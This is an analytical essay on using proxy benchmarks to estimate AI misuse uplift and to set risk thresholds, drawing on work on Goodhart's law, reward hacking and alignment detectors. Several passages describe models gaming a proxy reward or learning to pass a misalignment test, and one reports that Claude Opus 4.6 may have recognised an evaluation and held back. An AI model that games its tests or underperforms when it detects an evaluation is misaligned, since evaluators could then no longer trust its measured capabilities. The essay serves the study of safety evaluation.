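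For misuse uplift, "good" would mean helpful to an attacker, so the same error could make a more dangerous model look safer than its predecessor. Claude Mythos 5's lower long-form virology scores may be a mild example. Anthropic attributed them to shorter answers.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found the opposite error in real models. They fine-tuned four small models on harmless tasks and then asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter often answered the unsafe questions the same way. The judge, Llama Guard 3, labeled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help. It flagged 27% of Qwen3 4B's answers before training on science questions and 49% after. An evaluator who relied on that increase could conclude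 that the model had become less safe when it had become less able to answer.

Even when the same judge scored the answers and the answers were coherent, the choice of benchmark affected whether a model appeared safer after a change. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on school mathematics, it gave harmful answers much less often than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but more often on a set of prompts from BeaverTails.

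Fine-tuning can also reorder models on a single benchmark. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares small models' scores before and after fine-tuning. For models with 240 million parameters, the correlation was 0.99 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but −0.31 on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. For models with a billion parameters, the WinoGrande correlation was 0.32. An evaluator who ranked the smaller models on WinoGrande before fine-tuning would have learned little about their order afterwards.

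### Drift and random audits

Once evaluators rely on a proxy, they stop collecting the evidence that would show it has stopped working. Under Schultzberg's release rule, only changes with middling scores go to an A/B test. If changes with very high scores stop helping users, the company has no trials that would show it.

In a simulation in the paper, a company considers 150 changes per period and promises that no more than 10% of the changes it releases will be harmful. From the seventh period on, large gains on the proxy are associated with worse outcomes, as might happen if developers had learned to please the judge. The company then releases about 19 changes per period, and about 6 of them (31%) are harmful. A statistical monitor on the A/B tests the company still runs detects the problem in 1.7% of runs of the simulation. When the company also A/B tests a random 40% of the changes it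 would otherwise have released without a test, the same kind of monitor detects the problem in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after it begins.

The audited changes have to be chosen at random so that they represent the rest. AI developers tend not to choose at random. Anthropic, for example, says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier, so the models most likely to go without a trial are those that other evidence has already cleared. The spot checks that Vaccaro and colleagues propose would serve as audits if developers chose the models at random. But the simulated company's audits amount to seven or eight trials per period, and a developer that releases a few models a year would collect evidence much more slowly.

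### Optimizing against the proxy

In the cases so far, the developer changed a model for some other reason and used the proxy to measure the effect. The proxy is less reliable when the developer changes the model to improve its proxy score. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) trace this remark to its original wording. Gasser et al. (2026) argue in *AI's Measurement Trap* that AI is especially exposed to this problem because developers now organize whole pipelines around public benchmarks and safety audits.

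Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a precise version for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns behavior that earns a high reward. They start from a *base policy*, the ordinary behavior that the designer had in mind. A proxy reward counts as reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. *Reward hacking* occurs if optimizing the proxy then leads to a lower true reward than the base policy earned:

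J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

Here π is the optimized policy, R is the true reward, and J is the average reward a policy earns. In one setting, a few self-driving cars regulate traffic among human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives normally, but a system trained to maximize average speed made commutes longer. Maximizing a proxy also lowered the true reward in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and when a language model was trained on human preferences.

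Checking the correlation again after training may not reveal that the proxy has stopped working. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found reward hacking even where proxy and true reward were clearly positively correlated. The correlation was lower for trained systems than for early ones but still high, and negative in only one of four environments. This is possible because correlation measures how two quantities vary together around their averages. Suppose the proxy and target values are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) before training and (11, −9), (12, −8) and (13, −7) after it. The correlation is 1 both times, but every target value has fallen by 10.

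*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, concludes that evaluators should examine whether each improvement in a surrogate brings a matching improvement in the target, not whether the two are correlated. Optimizing the surrogate is useful only while that match holds, so on this view evaluators should keep checking it as optimization continues. This is sound advice when the target is merely slow to measure, but for misuse uplift each check would require another human trial, and even that would measure only the reference.

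Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute make a related argument about alignment, which is whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, they point out that nobody can safely test a powerful system by putting it in a position to do serious harm, so research has to aim at proxies, such as honesty tests. If AI agents do this research and developers train them on human approval, the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to notice. Training agents on an easier task, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, doesn't avoid the problem, because the training can be no better than the tests.

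Their argument concerns future systems, and they don't measure how often such errors occur. But the reasoning also applies to a developer that trains a model to score low on a misuse benchmark. Training removes the dangerous behavior that the benchmark detects, so any dangerous behavior that remains is the kind it misses. In most fields, later failures would expose the error, but with misuse the first clear failure could be an attack.

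### Holding a proxy back from training

One reply is that a proxy can stay useful for longer if developers use it only to check finished models. The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates this with a list of training methods, 10% of which produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a slight adjustment is enough to get a misaligned model through.

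If the developer trains models to pass the test, the misaligned ones probably learn to pass too, so a pass means little and the chance that the model is aligned stays at about 10%. Suppose the developer instead finishes each model, applies the test, discards any that fail and tries another method at random. Then

P(aligned | pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

The models that pass are a fair sample of all models that would pass, so the test keeps its original accuracy. The same is true of safeguards against misuse, if a developer tries several and keeps a private benchmark out of training.

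Only 18% of models pass, so the developer would train between five and six on average to get one that does, and discard the rest. The benefit also depends heavily on the starting figures. The post calculates that if 1% of models are aligned and aligned ones are twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned to only 2%. A commenter objects that training methods probably succeed or fail together. If none of them works, one model in ten will still pass by luck, and a developer who keeps trying will eventually accept one. A long run of failures should therefore lower confidence in the model that finally passes.

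Training on the test can be better for the developer than holding it back, even if passing it is then no evidence of alignment. This would be the case if training on it early taught models the intended behavior and raised the share of aligned models above 50%. Whether training has this effect depends on the test, and nobody has the data to determine this for misuse proxies.

Developers can also limit how hard they optimize the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty for departing from the base policy can protect the true reward, and that a proxy more strongly correlated with that reward needs a smaller penalty. In their experiments, a penalty based on the situations a system reaches, as well as the actions it takes, improved the true reward in every setting. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains a system against a set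 of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward, which makes it harder for the system to exploit any one proxy's flaws. Both methods require some idea of how strongly the proxy correlates with the target, which evaluators of misuse uplift don't have.

Even a private benchmark loses some value with use. Developers usually build on earlier versions that scored well, rather than picking their next attempt at random as in the example. According to the post, this can overfit a model to the test, though in practice much less than training on the test directly.

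## From a ranking to a risk threshold

The fifth premise is that a ranking is enough for the decision, but most safety frameworks base decisions on how dangerous a model is, not where it ranks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* collects the wording that companies use for their thresholds. Google DeepMind's threshold for biological and similar weapons is uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale," and OpenAI's is meaningful help to novices in creating known threats. Both describe a level of danger that all the models on a panel, or none of them, might exceed.

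### Why order cannot locate a threshold

Let Tᵢ be model i's true uplift, t the highest uplift that a regulator will accept, and c any positive number. The proof takes two lines:

1. Tᵢ + c > Tⱼ + c exactly when Tᵢ > Tⱼ, so a measure that uses only order has the same value for T and T + c.
2. Adding c pushes every model with an uplift between t − c and t over the threshold, so the set of models above t can change.

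Suppose six models have uplifts of 2, 3, 4, 10, 12 and 30 percentage points and the limit is 15. Only one model exceeds it. If every uplift were 14 points higher, all six would exceed it, but each candidate proxy would have the same τ and ρ. MMRV and the ordinary correlation wouldn't change either, because a constant shift cancels out of both.

Li (2026) states this result formally in *UpliftBench*. In that paper, "uplift" means the estimated effect of a treatment, such as an advertisement or a training course, on each individual, and is unrelated to misuse. An organization might treat everyone whose estimated effect is at least zero. Two statistical models that rank people identically can then lead it to treat different people if one model's estimates are all higher by a constant.

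Li also measured the effect on data from a job-training experiment. Choosing a statistical model by any of three common ranking metrics led to an estimated rate of bad outcomes 14–15% higher than choosing by that rate directly. For one of the metrics, setting the cutoff from data instead of fixing it at zero removed 81% of the excess. The excess disappeared when the task was to treat a fixed share of people, since that requires only ranking them. The size of the effect is uncertain because all ten test sets were re-splits of data from the same experiment, but the proof doesn't depend on that size.

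### Anchors and a curve

To turn a proxy score into a level of uplift, an evaluator needs *anchor models*, which are models with known scores on both the proxy and the reference measure. The evaluator then fits a curve through the anchors and estimates how far a new model might be from that curve.

Even a sophisticated numerical score needs anchoring. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one scale, using the formula

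score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark. On this scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which they acknowledge isn't informative by itself.

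To make the scale easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues related it to *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of time horizon on about 60% of the models with both values and checked it on the rest, where R² was 0.85. One mathematics benchmark alone reached 0.97, but on only about ten models, and they warn that high correlations are easy to get with so few. They couldn't try 20 of the 38 benchmarks because each had fewer than five models in common with the time-horizon data. No uplift trial so far has enough models to fit a curve by that standard.

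Suppose three anchor models score 20%, 40% and 60% on a proxy and have measured uplifts of 2, 4 and 8 percentage points. A new model scores 80%, and the limit is 12 points. The proxy ranks the anchors perfectly, and any rising curve makes the new model the most dangerous of the four. Its estimated uplift depends on which curve the evaluator chooses:

| Curve fitted to the three anchors | Estimated uplift of the new model |
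|---|---|
| S-shaped, leveling off at 10 points | 9.3 |
| Straight line | 10.7 |
| Doubling with every 20% on the proxy | 16.0 |

All three curves pass within 0.7 points of every anchor, but they put the new model on different sides of the limit. Even if the evaluator knew that the straight line was right, the usual 95% prediction interval would run from −8 to 30 points. With twelve anchors, four at each score, and the same scatter around the line, it would narrow to between 8.4 and 13.0 points. The narrower interval still includes the limit, and it is valid only if the line continues beyond the last anchor.

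The new model is usually beyond the anchors, because evaluators mostly want to know about models more capable than any they have tested. Ho and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they extended their trend to October 2028. They forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

### From benchmark scores to expected harm

An evaluator without enough anchors can ask experts to draw the curve. Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, describe a six-step method for this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They developed it for cyberattacks.

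The first three steps are to choose attack scenarios, break each one into parts that experts can estimate, and estimate the harm without AI. For a given scenario,

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product if the attack requires several steps in a row.

The fourth step is to select benchmarks as *key risk indicators*, measurements that stand in for the missing evidence about real attacks. Murray and colleagues require a benchmark to be unsaturated, meaning that the best models still score well below the maximum. Researchers must also accept it, as measured by citations and use on leaderboards, and experts must find it relevant to the scenario. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues also want realistic tasks that can be ordered by difficulty.

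In the fifth step, experts consider about five tasks from the benchmark, ranging from easy to hard. For each task, they imagine a model that reliably solves it and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. They estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group with this model could develop a certain kind of malware. Each expert gives a best guess and a lowest and highest plausible value, says how confident they are that the true value lies in that range, and revises these answers after a group discussion. Interpolating between the estimates for each task gives a curve that maps benchmark performance to risk.

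The last step is to combine the estimates by simulation. Each run draws one value for every uncertain quantity and calculates the harm, so many runs give a range of possible results.

In an invented example, there are 50 attempts a year without AI, 4% succeed, and each success causes $5 million in harm, for an expected harm of $10 million. Experts think a new model would raise attempts to 60 and the success rate to 6%, which makes the expected harm $18 million. If the limit on added harm is $10 million, the best estimate of $8 million is within it. But if the success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 9%, the added harm could be from $5 million to $17 million. A ranking of models by benchmark score doesn't include the number of attempts, the success rate, the harm per success, or the uncertainty in these estimates.

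Ranking agreement could still help at the fourth step. Murray and colleagues select benchmarks by resemblance, assigning to each part of an attack the one with the most relevant tasks. If uplift on that part had been measured for several models, an evaluator could instead choose the relevant benchmark that ranked those models most accurately, then use the experts' curve to estimate the level. Checking the agreement would also test the experts' assumption that models with higher scores help attackers more.

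The method's weakness is that its levels are opinions. In one check, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of twelve baseline probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This suggests the expert could recognize a wrong number, but it doesn't show that the other nine were right, and the check didn't cover the effects of AI. Expert opinion about those effects can be wrong, as it was in the forecasts for the laboratory trial with novices. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before future uplift studies, which would be a much stronger test.

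### Uplift that differs by stage

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies this method to biological weapons and concludes that nobody can yet set a defensible minimum threshold. It divides an attack into six stages: ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion. The evidence about uplift varies greatly between them:

| Part of the attack | Evidence about uplift |
|---|---|
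| Ideation | Large, with the main question set saturated |
| Enhancement | Still rising; the best models score about 52% on VCT and experts about 22% |
| Whole attack | Low and uncertain |

For the whole attack, the paper relies on Anthropic's expert trials. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below 2.0, the warning level Anthropic had set in advance, and Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The paper cautions that the trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, and that Opus 4.6 may have recognized the test and held back. An evaluator therefore can't tell whether the true ratio has passed 2.0, or even which of the two models gives more uplift.

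The stages matter because their probabilities multiply. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through ideation and a 0.2% chance of getting through all the other stages, for an overall chance of 0.1%. A model that makes ideation certain doubles the overall chance to 0.2%, and further help with ideation can't raise it any higher. If a later model also quadruples the chance of getting through a difficult stage, the overall chance rises to 0.8%. Both models would have perfect scores on an ideation benchmark, but an attacker using the second would be four times as likely to succeed.

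Attackers may also have several routes through a stage. If they can try two independent routes with a 10% chance each, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. A calculation based on a single route would underestimate the risk. The paper proposes basing a future threshold on uplift at acquisition, formulation and delivery, the stages now hardest to get through. Experts haven't yet published the necessary estimates for those stages.

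For cyberattacks, the paper does propose a threshold, based on a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. A model reaches the lowest level if it completes the whole attack at least once with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. No model released before 2026 did so. GPT-5.5 then completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. This threshold needs no curve because the test itself defines the level, but the level measures performance in a simulation, not harm. The budget must also be fixed because models do better with more tokens, and a larger budget could put every model over the threshold without changing their order.

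The paper would apply the threshold only when the lower confidence bound on the completion rate is above zero, to avoid relying on one lucky attempt. But with the exact interval it specifies, a single success always puts the bound above zero. One completion in ten attempts gives a lower bound of 0.25%, and two give 2.5%, so requiring a bound above 1% would exclude the single success. A more cautious rule might use the upper bound instead, since even zero completions in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%.

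### When the best models all score near the maximum

A saturated benchmark can't even reliably rank the strongest models, which are usually the ones that matter most. In the formula from Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit of capability apart. With α = 1, a one-unit gap in the middle of a benchmark's range produces a score difference of about 24 points (38% and 62%). Near the top, where the models are four and five units above the benchmark's difficulty, the same gap produces a difference of 1.1 points (98.2% and 99.3%). On a test of 100 questions, the standard error of that difference is 1.6 points, so the weaker model could easily tie or come first.

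Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation in these terms, as the loss of a reliable difference between the top models. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models, Δ, with its standard error:

saturation index = exp(−(Δ / SE)²)

By this index, 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The count depends on how the standard error is calculated. The default calculation treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n, which makes the error larger. When n was used instead, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order (ρ = 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category out of five.

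The problem begins before scores reach the maximum. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) examined five benchmarks question by question and found that each was most informative about models below its own 90th percentile of capability.

Evaluators who lack harder tests may also notice a dangerous model late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model an evaluation as a search for the highest level of danger that a model demonstrably reaches. If tests above a threshold y* have a constant sensitivity r, the chance of detecting that a model at level y has crossed it is

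1 − exp(−r(y − y*))

With r = 1, an evaluator has a 63% chance of detecting a model one unit over the threshold. With r = 0.2 the chance is 18%, and with no tests at that level it is zero, however far over the threshold the model is. The equation is theoretical and nobody has measured r, but it supports the paper's advice to develop some much harder tests before models reach that level of difficulty.

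Evaluators can learn something about a model's ability on hard problems from how it solves easy ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this using only transcripts of correct answers. A language model compared new models' transcripts with those of older models, whose abilities on harder questions were already known. Predictions of the new models' abilities based on these comparisons had an average squared error 5.3 times lower than a baseline that gave every new model the older models' average. That baseline is easy to beat, since new models are usually better than old ones.

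The method also failed when a new kind of model appeared. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which work through a problem at length before answering. A curve fitted to older models can therefore be inaccurate when capability jumps.

### Decisions that need only an order

A ranking is enough for deciding how to distribute a fixed resource. If a government institute can afford three uplift trials this year, it can run them on the three models that rank highest on the proxy. It doesn't need to know beforehand how dangerous those models are, because the trials will measure that. The same applies to choosing which models outside experts should try to misuse first. A weighted tau suits these decisions better than an ordinary one, since mistakes in ranking the safest models don't affect the choice.

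An evaluator can also compare a new model with one already judged acceptable. If the new model ranks lower on the proxy, and the proxy orders that pair correctly, its uplift is acceptable too. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses such comparisons. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer need not publish a summary of its risk report for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that similarity can exempt a model from independent outside evaluation, and that the judgment of similarity depends on benchmark performance and features such as architecture.

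A ranking can show that one model is safer than another, but not that two models are similarly safe, because it doesn't measure how far apart they are. If each new model is allowed one percentage point more uplift than the last accepted one, ten releases could add ten points even though every model passes its comparison. Comparing every model with the same original reference would prevent this. Even then, close pairs are the most likely to be ranked in the wrong order, so a new model that ranks just below the reference deserves more checking than one far below it.

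Rankings are more useful when an anchor is near the limit. In the earlier example, the new model ranked above an anchor with 8 points of uplift, so its own uplift could still have been above or below the limit of 12. If that anchor's uplift had been 13 points, the ranking alone would have shown that the new model was over the limit, whatever the shape of the curve. An evaluator with money for only a few trials should therefore run some of them on models thought to be close to the limit. The evaluator can then clear models that rank below an anchor just under the limit and flag models that rank above an anchor just over it.
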